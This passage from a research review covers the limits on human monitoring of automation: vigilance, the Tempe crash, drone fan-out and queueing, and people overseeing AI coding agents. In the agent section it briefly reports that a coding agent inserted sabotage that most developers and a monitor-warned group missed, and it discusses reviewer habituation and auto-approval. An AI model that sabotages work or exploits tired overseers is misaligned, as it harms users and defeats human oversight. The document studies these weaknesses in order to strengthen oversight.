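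Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how general the pattern is. Much of the evidence comes from novices doing simplified tasks in a laboratory. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find the expected trade-off in experiments where licensed operators ran a realistic nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. This could be because, in real control rooms, a crew shares the work, the operators have trained for years, and a fault usually sets off other alarms.

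Their result is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large in a power station as in student experiments. It is weaker evidence that no trade-off exists there, because licensed crews are scarce and experiments with few crews can easily miss a real effect. It is also unclear in advance which details matter. White reviewed research on errors by operators who monitor a system without helping to control it, in *A Qualitative Systems Dynamic Model of Human Monitoring of Automated systems*, and found too little data to quantify the causes. The trade-off is most plausible where a person with limited training supervises a system alone, as in a partly automated car.

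### Too little capacity, or attention elsewhere?

Operators may miss a failure because they have too many things to track, in which case they need fewer, or because they are attending to something else and could keep up if they tried. The experiments give some ways to tell which is happening.

The constant-reliability group had enough capacity to catch failures but put their attention elsewhere. People did not miss failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so the gauges alone were not too demanding. Adding steering and fuel management did not exceed people's limits either, because the group whose computer varied in reliability had the same three tasks and caught most failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system reallocated tasks between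 them and the computer during the work, which also suggests that they had the capacity.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that people perform badly with too little to do because their attentional capacity shrinks when work becomes too easy. If they are right, an operator who has watched quietly for an hour has less attention available in a crisis, however willing he or she may be. The people who had only the gauges to watch did very well, though by this theory they should have done worst. But a malfunction occurred about every 40 seconds, so they were hardly idle, and the theory could still hold for a driver on an empty motorway.

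Limited capacity better explains the delays in Thackray's radar simulation, where students monitoring more aircraft took longer to notice a malfunction. They were trying to watch everything, but there was too much to read. Fewer aircraft, or possibly better trackers, would help in that case, but neither would do much for someone who has stopped looking.

Neither description fits rare targets or slow takeovers well. Someone who misses a tool in a suitcase looks in the right place but stops too soon. An operator who takes over slowly may be giving the problem full attention but lack recent practice or knowledge of how the situation arose.

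### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber was developing the car's automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, supervise only this car, and take over when necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had been driving for 19 minutes before the crash. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of her path. The developers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so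 the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving.

The operator looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the system was driving. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

By then the operator could not have stopped in time. The car was moving at about 20 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking, and hard braking takes about another 29, so the car needed about 59 metres to stop, the distance it covered in three seconds. If Herzberg was visible when the sensors first detected her, the operator had a little under three seconds to notice her and still be able to stop, but was looking down the whole time. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would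 probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Moray and Inagaki's defence of looking away doesn't apply well to the Uber safety driver. Uber had given her no other urgent work that competed with watching the road, and missing a hazard could kill someone. But explaining the crash only by her behaviour leaves out the conditions that make complacency likely. She was alone, at night, in a car that had handled most situations it met, and nothing warned her in time when it failed.

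The Board found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and gave her resulting failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. Its managers could check on operators by reviewing video from inside the cars but rarely did.

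## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

Uber's test operator supervised only one car. Organisations that fly drones often want one person to look after several, and Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, point out that having fewer operators saves on wages and training. Tracking capacity doesn't determine how many drones one person can handle, because a drone that flies itself along a route, unlike a target in a tracking trial, needs attention only now and then, and the operator can find it on a map after looking away. The number therefore depends mostly on how long each machine can be left alone and how long the operator takes to help it.

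### Fan-out

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one operator can keep working at once. They estimate it from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine performs acceptably without help, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. The basic formula, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) give it in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, is

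fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) before it needs 30 seconds of help (its interaction time), the operator can help four other drones in the meantime, so one person can run five (120/30 + 1 = 5). Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the number to nine, and so does halving the interaction time to 15 seconds.

This figure is an ideal, since it assumes that the five drones need help one after another and that the operator never gets a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the same operator could handle 3.5 drones, or three in practice.

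The estimate also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. If an employer demands that a drone stay closer to its route, the drone will need correcting sooner, so its neglect time and the fan-out both fall. Crandall (2009) considers the two time measures valuable but not enough on their own.

### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula because machines often have to wait for help. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both kinds of waiting time (*WT*) to the interaction time:

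fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

*IT* already includes the time the operator spends deciding what to do. If each 30-second interaction in the example comes with 30 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls from five to three (120/60 + 1 = 3).

The formula treats a minute of waiting like a minute of work, which is only roughly right. While one drone waits, the operator is usually busy with another, so the wait takes no extra operator time. It still counts against capacity because the drone performs badly while it waits. Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, so a figure measured with four may not hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

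Researchers measured waiting times in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones. Most had military or flying experience. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and authorised the drones to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because of problems the operator had not noticed. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four kinds of computer support the operator had. The drop was smallest with the most automated kind, in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

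Another version warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. When there were many changes to deal with, people using this version left drones in queues for longer than people with a simple timeline did, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. More help from the computer therefore didn't always let people supervise more machines.

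The 264 seconds may overstate how much people failed to notice. The experimenters counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator did nothing about it and was not doing anything else, but they judged this from mouse clicks. An operator who was studying the screen to work out what to do would have looked the same as one who had seen nothing. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are also uncertain.

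### When several machines need help at once

Queues form even when the operator has enough time on average. Suppose that the drones in the example still fly for 120 seconds and need 30 seconds of help on average, but that both times vary at random. For *N* drones, standard queueing theory gives the share of time the operator has nothing to do as

*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *k*)!] × (*IT*/*NT*)ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *N*,

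and the average wait before the operator starts to help as

*N* × *IT*/(1 − *P*₀) − *NT* − *IT*.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Time each drone performs acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 6 seconds | 77% |
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 73% |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 69% |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 64% |
| 8 | 97% | 98 seconds | 48% |

These figures assume that the operator notices every problem immediately. Even so, the average wait with five drones is 37 seconds, longer than the 30-second wait that reduces the fan-out from five to three.

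In the table, each extra drone makes the others wait a little longer, with no point at which the operator suddenly fails. The right number to supervise therefore depends on how much harm a wait does. A 37-second wait is acceptable for a drone that can circle safely, but not for a car heading for a stationary lorry. An operator can reduce the harm by helping the most urgent machine first, provided the display shows which one that is.

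Problems that affect every machine at the same time are worse. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume in their modelling that the robots do independent tasks, and the table makes a similar assumption. These assumptions fail when a storm or a lost radio link affects all the machines at once. If all five drones need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes.

The effect grows with the size of the fleet. If driverless cars each need one minute of remote help for every 59 minutes they drive alone, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 60. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 60 cars stop and need help at once, the last one will wait 59 minutes. An employer who staffs for the average workload will have the worst shortage of operators in emergencies like this, when they are needed most.

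### Monitoring fifteen drones, controlling three

Porat and colleagues tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room and improved the display between tests. Their results show that the number of systems one person can supervise depends heavily on the operator's task.

In the first study, five operators only monitored the drones' condition, such as their engine readings. They began with five drones and a paper checklist, and could see the readings for only one drone at a time. Checking one drone took five minutes, so a full round took 25. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

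The experimenters then put all the readings on one screen and marked any that were abnormal. Operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, and did just as well with ten drones. In a later version, each drone had a single icon on a map, and an alert appeared when the drone left its route. Operators managed 15 to 17 drones this way.

Graphs of how each reading had changed made it easier to find the cause of a fault. Operators had needed 13 minutes on average, and now took less than five in 95% of cases. But the graphs also encouraged them to spend longer investigating, which increased the interaction time in the formula and lowered the fan-out to about ten drones. The graphs may still be worth using if finding the cause matters more than supervising a larger fleet.

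The same five people took part throughout, in sessions at least a month apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But they were already experienced, so practice is unlikely to explain the increase from five drones to 15.

Controlling what the drones did was much harder. Ten operators had to guard a building, follow a suspicious car and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven gave up before the end of the four-minute scenario. The same operators had done better with two drones than with one when both drones followed the same car, keeping a camera locked on to it 42% of the time instead of 31%.

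Lone operators later coped with three drones when all three drones watched the same building and the operators had tools that, for example, made one drone follow another. They missed 3% of the vehicles that went in or out, while teams of three people with three drones missed 1%. The teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for lone operators. They also took 13 minutes to settle into the task, while lone operators took three and a half. With four video feeds, some lone operators ignored the fourth.

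A video feed is hard to neglect because an operator who looks away may miss something entirely. This makes the job more like a tracking trial, and the limit of about three is close to the limits on following objects and knowing which is which. The match could be a coincidence, since the operators also had to steer cameras and remember three separate assignments, and the samples were small.

Doing two jobs for one machine can be harder than doing one job for five. In a study of ground robots that patrolled a fence, pairs of operators who split the driving and the watching missed 3% of obstacles. Operators working alone missed 6% when they did both jobs for one robot and 4% when they only watched the cameras of five. Only three people took part in the last two tests, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results suggest that the number of machines is a poor measure of an operator's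 workload.

Porat and colleagues recommend that each operator normally control two drones, take a third when necessary, and supervise up to six if the areas they cover are related. They also report that other researchers found higher numbers with more automation. Operators could control four or five vehicles when the computer needed their approval to act, and eight to 12 when it acted unless they objected.

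### One drone or two

In 2003, the US Army used four people to operate one reconnaissance drone. One commanded the mission, one handled take-off and landing, one flew the drone and one worked the camera. The Army wanted one person to fly several drones and work their cameras. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested how this would affect performance.

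Thirty-six student pilots flew one simulated drone in one mission and two in another, with a separate screen for each drone. They had to fly to a series of ten targets and answer questions about each one. On the way, they looked for camouflaged bunkers in the camera picture and watched four gauges for faults, each lasting about 30 seconds. A third of the pilots steered by hand and read everything from the screen, a third heard their instructions and fault alarms, and a third had an autopilot.

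| | Bunkers found, one drone | Bunkers found, two drones | Faults detected, one drone | Faults detected, two drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Spoken instructions and alarms | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

Pilots who steered by hand kept to the route and reported on the main targets about as well with two drones as with one, but they put this main task ahead of monitoring, which got worse. Someone who judged them only by whether they reached their targets would miss this decline.

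Changing the equipment made more difference than removing a drone. Pilots flying two drones with an autopilot found more bunkers than pilots steering a single drone by hand. Alarms nearly eliminated missed faults but did not help pilots find bunkers, because no alarm could signal a bunker.

Whether two drones are too many also depends on what the employer wants. If each route has 100 bunkers, a pilot who steers two drones by hand and finds 40% of the bunkers on each route will find 80, compared with 57 for a pilot with one drone on one route. Two drones are better for searching as much ground as possible, and one is better if missing a bunker on that route could get somebody killed. Fan-out includes this choice only implicitly, in the definition of acceptable performance.

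### Three, six or nine ships

In some tasks, people cannot handle even three objects well. In *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people online to find a hostile ship among three, six or nine. Participants did not have to be professional sailors. They moved their own ship one step at a time, and the other ships moved at the same time. The hostile ship either closed in on them or copied their movements from a distance. About a quarter of the other ships' steps were random, so a single step was weak evidence of whether a ship was hostile. Participants could take up to 35 steps before deciding.

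Participants identified the hostile ship 53% of the time. The experimenters subtracted the score expected from guessing, which was 16% with three ships, 10% with six and 8% with nine, and found no reliable difference between the three displays.

Subtracting the chance score makes performance on larger displays look slightly better relative to smaller ones. By the usual correction for guessing, someone who scores 45 points above chance knows the answer 54% of the time with three ships but 49% with nine. The subtraction could therefore have hidden a small decline as the number of ships increased.

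People took more steps when there were more ships, averaging 15.3 with three, 17.5 with six and 19.8 with nine. The extra steps may have compensated for the extra ships, or remembering how even three ships had moved may already have exceeded what people could hold in mind. People who took more steps were more accurate (*r* = 0.57), yet on average people stopped after little more than half of the 35 steps available. An operator doing this sort of task may gain more from a display that records past movements than from having fewer ships to watch.

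### Keeping discs apart

People can handle more objects when they can act on them. In *Interactive Multiple Object Tracking (iMOT)* (Thornton, Bülthoff and colleagues, 2014), 24 young adults played a tablet game, loosely based on air traffic control games, in which identical discs drifted around the screen. Players had to keep the discs from colliding for 30 seconds by dragging them onto new paths. The next trial had one more disc after a success and one fewer after a collision.

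At one degree per second, players managed 8.4 discs on average. In a second experiment with 16 people, the discs moved at two degrees per second, and players could control 6.6 discs but track only 4.0 in the standard task.

This is easier to understand as fan-out than as tracking. Players touched discs about 34 times in each successful 30-second trial, or a little more than once a second. With eight discs, each one went about seven seconds between touches. Players also had no targets to remember, because every disc mattered equally. A disc they lost track of was still on the screen, so they only had to find the pairs about to meet.

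Players had a collision in 13 of their 30 trials on average, because the game got harder after each success. That rate would be unacceptable in air traffic control, so 8.4 is not a safe number to supervise.

Controlling and tracking may still rely on some of the same abilities. People who were good at one tended to be good at the other, but the correlation was only 0.37 and could have been due to chance. It rose to 0.72 when the experimenters left out two outliers. In a third experiment, people who did both tasks with the same discs got worse at preventing collisions but better at tracking, so touching the discs evidently did not distract them from tracking.

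### Rules for remote operators

Current US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, let a pilot fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Most drones must also stay in sight of the pilot or observers, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an article from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. This makes large fleets impractical regardless of the operator's abilities.

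The FAA has proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. They would cover uses such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying, at or below 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) reports that the agency expects these flights to be mostly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising, and would not require that person to hold a pilot's certificate. Each company would have to name an operations supervisor responsible for safety and adequate staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

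If drones fly almost entirely by themselves, fan-out is no longer a useful guide to staffing. Suppose that a drone needs two minutes of help for every 2,000 minutes in the air. The basic formula gives 1,001 drones per person. With ten drones in the air, the supervisor would get a call for help about once every three hours and might be slow to understand the problem. With 100, a call would come every 20 minutes and the supervisor would be busy about a tenth of the time. A larger fleet could therefore keep a supervisor more alert, until it grew so large that drones waited dangerously long for help. The best number of drones per supervisor would lie between these extremes. It would also have to be low enough to keep enough people on duty for a storm that forces every drone to land.

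## Do these limits apply to people overseeing AI agents?

People who oversee AI agents mostly read. A software developer might run three agents at once in separate windows, one adding a feature to a website, one fixing a bug and one writing tests. Each agent repeatedly plans, acts and checks the result, and keeps a log. The developer skims the logs, corrects plans, answers the agents' questions, and accepts or refuses their requests to run a command or change a file. When an agent finishes, the developer decides whether its work is fit to use.

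Supervising AI agents resembles supervising drones that fly themselves, since each agent needs attention only now and then. But an agent's state is spread over pages of text instead of shown on a few gauges. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that one user's task produces roughly 3,200 words, which take more than 13 minutes to read at a normal speed of 238 words per minute. The paper also cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. A person reading nonstop could therefore follow only 11% to 16% of the output of one agent writing nonstop.

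Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they all wrote continuously at those speeds, keeping up would take at least 190,000 people reading at every moment. The real number would be lower because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, but people can still read only a small part of what so many agents write.

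### Which limits carry over

Spatial interference and the advantage of having targets in both hemifields have no clear counterpart in overseeing AI agents. Tracked discs interfere with each other when they come close together, but a reader looks straight at one passage at a time, and a log in the next window doesn't merge with it. Speed matters less because a reader can scroll back through a log that went past too fast.

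Watching for signs that an agent has stopped is closer to tracking. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, ten of whom arranged their windows so they could see every agent at a glance. Some watched for a spinning symbol to stop. In the tracking experiments, people noticed a square stopping more readily than a square changing shape. A symbol that stops moving may therefore be a good signal, but applying that result to agents is an analogy.

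The other limits have clearer counterparts, with varying amounts of evidence behind them.

| Limit | Counterpart with AI agents | Evidence from people supervising agents |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow more objects than they can identify | Forgetting what each agent is doing, or what instructions it has | Interviews and ratings |
| People miss failures, especially rare ones in reliable machines | Accepting flawed work that looks right | Experiments with one agent, and records of approvals over months |
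| People take over slowly when out of the loop | Having to work out what an agent has done before correcting it | Interviews and ratings |

Forgetting what each agent is doing is a failure to keep information current, as in identity tracking. Suppose a developer spends four minutes with each of three agents in turn, so that each agent works alone for eight minutes between visits. An agent that writes 40 tokens per second without pausing adds about 14,000 words in that time, which takes about an hour to read. A person who loses track of a disc can't recover it, but a developer who forgets what an agent is doing can find out by taking the time to read enough of its log.

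One developer told Long and colleagues about forgetting the instructions given in the first window before returning to it, then having trouble finding them. Seven of the 14 developers kept written notes of each agent's plans and decisions so they didn't have to rely on memory.

### How many agents do people run?

Eight of those 14 developers most often ran three agents at once, and most of the group ran two to four. The most each developer had ever run ranged from three to eight, though one also described giving small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes other developers who describe running three to eight.

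The usual number of agents is close to the number of discs people can track, but probably for different reasons. Developers started another agent when they would otherwise have had to wait for the first, so the number depended on how long agents could work alone. By the basic fan-out formula, a developer can run three agents if each works alone for twice as long as it takes the developer to deal with it. The number also depended on the work. Eleven of the 14 developers divided their projects so that agents wouldn't change the same files, and one found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

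These people had chosen to work this way, and all of them worked in the researchers' own organisation at Microsoft. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) has a similar limitation, since 12 of its 17 developers worked for one company. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to review the work afterwards instead of watching it.

Long and colleagues then ran an experiment with 16 people, nearly all of whom had limited experience running agents in parallel. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the ordinary tools, and another 20 minutes to complete six jobs in a different project with a new tool. The new tool planned which jobs could run side by side, kept a summary for each agent, and showed on a dashboard when an agent had finished or needed an answer.

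| | Ordinary tools | With planning and dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Rating for noticing that an agent had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Rating for feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in feeling in control was not. The dashboard also didn't make people feel more successful at redirecting agents. Some said that switching between windows had made them rebuild their understanding of each agent's work, and that they did this less when a summary was available. The dashboard may therefore help people notice that an agent needs them while leaving them less prepared to help. The experimenters didn't measure how long people took to catch up with an agent's work, so the evidence on this point is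 only ratings and comments.

The average of 3.25 agents doesn't show how many agents a person can safely supervise. Participants didn't have to review the code, and the experimenters checked only that each completed job matched a real change. The planning tool also proposed how many agents to start, so some of the increase may reflect its advice rather than participants having attention to spare.

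### What people miss with one agent

Tests of whether people catch an agent's mistakes have given worse results, even with a single agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the check. People could find a silent defect only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

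People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference.

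People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Longer checking probably helped, but the 10.8 minutes also includes the time spent on the repair. Some of those who failed made only general checks, some ran tests that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. More time would help those who made only general checks more than those who misread the evidence.

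A visible failure may make people more alert only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 cases came from six people, and overall people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

A limit on how many agents a person can supervise can't explain these misses, because each person supervised only one. Rarity can't explain them either, since four of every six solutions started out wrong. People supervising a more reliable agent might miss an even larger share of its mistakes, as they do with reliable machines and rare targets. Professional developers might miss fewer, because they know their own projects and have more to lose than volunteers in a laboratory.

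Warnings and better displays don't always solve the problem. Long and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring program gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate.

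### Approving again and again

People may also check less as they gain experience with agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The proportion approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

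Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Agents were not submitting smaller changes either. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

That argument is weak because the agents received updates during those months, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Researchers could separate the two explanations by slipping code with known defects into reviewers' normal work, as others did with mammograms.

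These data also cover months, so they can't show a vigilance decrement within one session. Evidence about single sessions comes mainly from users' own reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust in the agent.

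If an agent sends 300 requests in a session and each takes 20 seconds to judge, the user spends 100 minutes on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in it. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people seldom report sessions in which it did no harm.

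Product designers have tried to reduce the number of requests, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that every method in current products has a drawback. Some let the agent do more without asking. Others confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, which protects the user only if it is set up correctly.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

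In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail. The queue of drones waiting for help can't exceed the number of drones, because a waiting drone sends no further requests. Agents can start new jobs while earlier ones await review, so their queue can grow without limit.

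If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each change and agents submit eight changes an hour, the reviewer can check only six of them. After an eight-hour day, 16 changes are waiting, which is more than two and a half hours of work, and the next day adds another 16. The reviewer has to check less carefully, turn work away or let it wait. The median wait for a review in Yu and colleagues' data rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing queue.

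Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this gets worse with time because overseeing agents makes people less able to do it well. In their account, users have to pursue a goal, judge the agent's work and approve its actions at the same time, so they take shortcuts to cope. They then get less practice at the underlying work, lose some of the skill needed to spot mistakes, and depend on the agent even more. This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants to AI agents. The claims about load and shortcuts fit the experiments above, but the claim that skills decline rests largely on research into other automation and on users' own accounts. Testing it would require following the same overseers for months and measuring how well they find known errors without an agent's help.

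Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to armed forces in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They contend that having an operator present doesn't guarantee oversight, because agents that adapt and delegate work to other agents make it harder for the operator to understand what is happening and leave less time to step in. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, partly because that would require experiments with human operators.

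### Does one person's span have to matter?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as work that an organisation spreads over several people and layers, which would avoid asking one person to keep up. In a hospital, one radiologist might correct an AI system's report on a patient, a system designer might check many reports for signs of declining accuracy, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the system retrained. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) likewise describes overseeing agents as allocating attention rather than giving commands.

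Sampling makes this practical for large numbers of agents. If a proportion *p* of completed jobs contains a certain fault, the chance of finding at least one among *n* randomly chosen jobs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of jobs contain a fault, checking about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agents have completed 30,000 jobs or 30 million. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 39%, as people did with the silent defects, they need about 770 checks. A fault in one job in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks even with perfect reviewers. Sampling therefore finds common faults well but is likely to miss rare disasters. It also finds faults only after the job is done, which is too late if an agent has already deleted the only copy of something.

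When actions are hard to undo, an automated guard can send the riskiest to a person for approval before they happen. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action may be less safe than sending only some, because reviewers tire and start to approve without looking. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer who sees them all catches 30% of the harmful ones, or three. If the guard sends only 100 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the less tired reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer stops 6.4 on average. But if those 100 actions include only three of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops an average of 2.4 at the same 80% rate, fewer than when reviewing everything.

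The gain depends on the guard correctly identifying where the risk lies. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a safeguard for this in a system that helps submarine crews monitor cyber attacks. The system would handle routine alerts itself, have the operator check one step or the full reasoning behind others, and pass the hardest to specialists ashore. It would also record every alert it handled alone and regularly make the operator review a sample, so the crew could discover if it was hiding real attacks. Conklin and colleagues would set the number of alerts according to how busy the crew is, which they would estimate from submarine data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. They have not yet tested whether such data predict how well people review alerts.

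Even if these methods work, each reviewer's capacity still matters for the cases that reach them. Reviewing a hundred actions a day at three minutes each takes five hours, and the reviewer has to understand each action without having followed the work that led to it.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Ordinary coding agents are not normally high-risk under the Act, so most of the people in the studies above would fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can:

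- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

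Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most silent defects even though the instructions had told them not to rely on the automatic check. Overseers could therefore still accept bad output after a provider has made them fully aware of the bias.

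Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. This leaves room for sampling and escalation instead of reading everything a system produces, as long as somebody can step in. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people tend to trust the system.

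## Which changes to the work help people keep watch?

Warning people about automation bias does little to prevent it, and neither training nor selection has yet produced operators who reliably keep watch for hours. Employers who want fewer missed failures therefore have to change the work. Changes to displays, shifts, tasks and alarms each help with a particular kind of miss, but experimenters have tested few of them on people doing their real jobs.

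### Displays that need less tracking

Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026), in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, turned tracking limits into advice for designers. They examined 40 animated charts from sources such as news sites, online forums and teaching software, and compared what each required viewers to do with published limits. Their limits of three or four objects to follow and one or two to identify come largely from the kind of tracking experiments described earlier, so they are not independent confirmation of those experiments.

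People track objects less well when the objects are close together, but a designer can space them out only if they can go anywhere on the screen. A drone's video window can, but moving an aircraft's symbol on a radar map would show the aircraft in the wrong place. The designer can make the map less crowded by hiding aircraft well above or below the controller's airspace, at the risk of hiding one that is about to enter it.

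Each half of the visual field seems to have its own tracking limit, so four video windows should be easier to follow with two on each side, but only while the operator looks at the middle of the screen.

With permanent labels, people don't have to remember which object is which. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a chart that shows a dot's country name only when the viewer points at it, so the viewer has to remember which dot is which country. Buck and Rantanen's students had the same difficulty when boxes hid the call signs. But labels take up space, and they are most likely to overlap when aircraft converge, which is when the controller most needs them.

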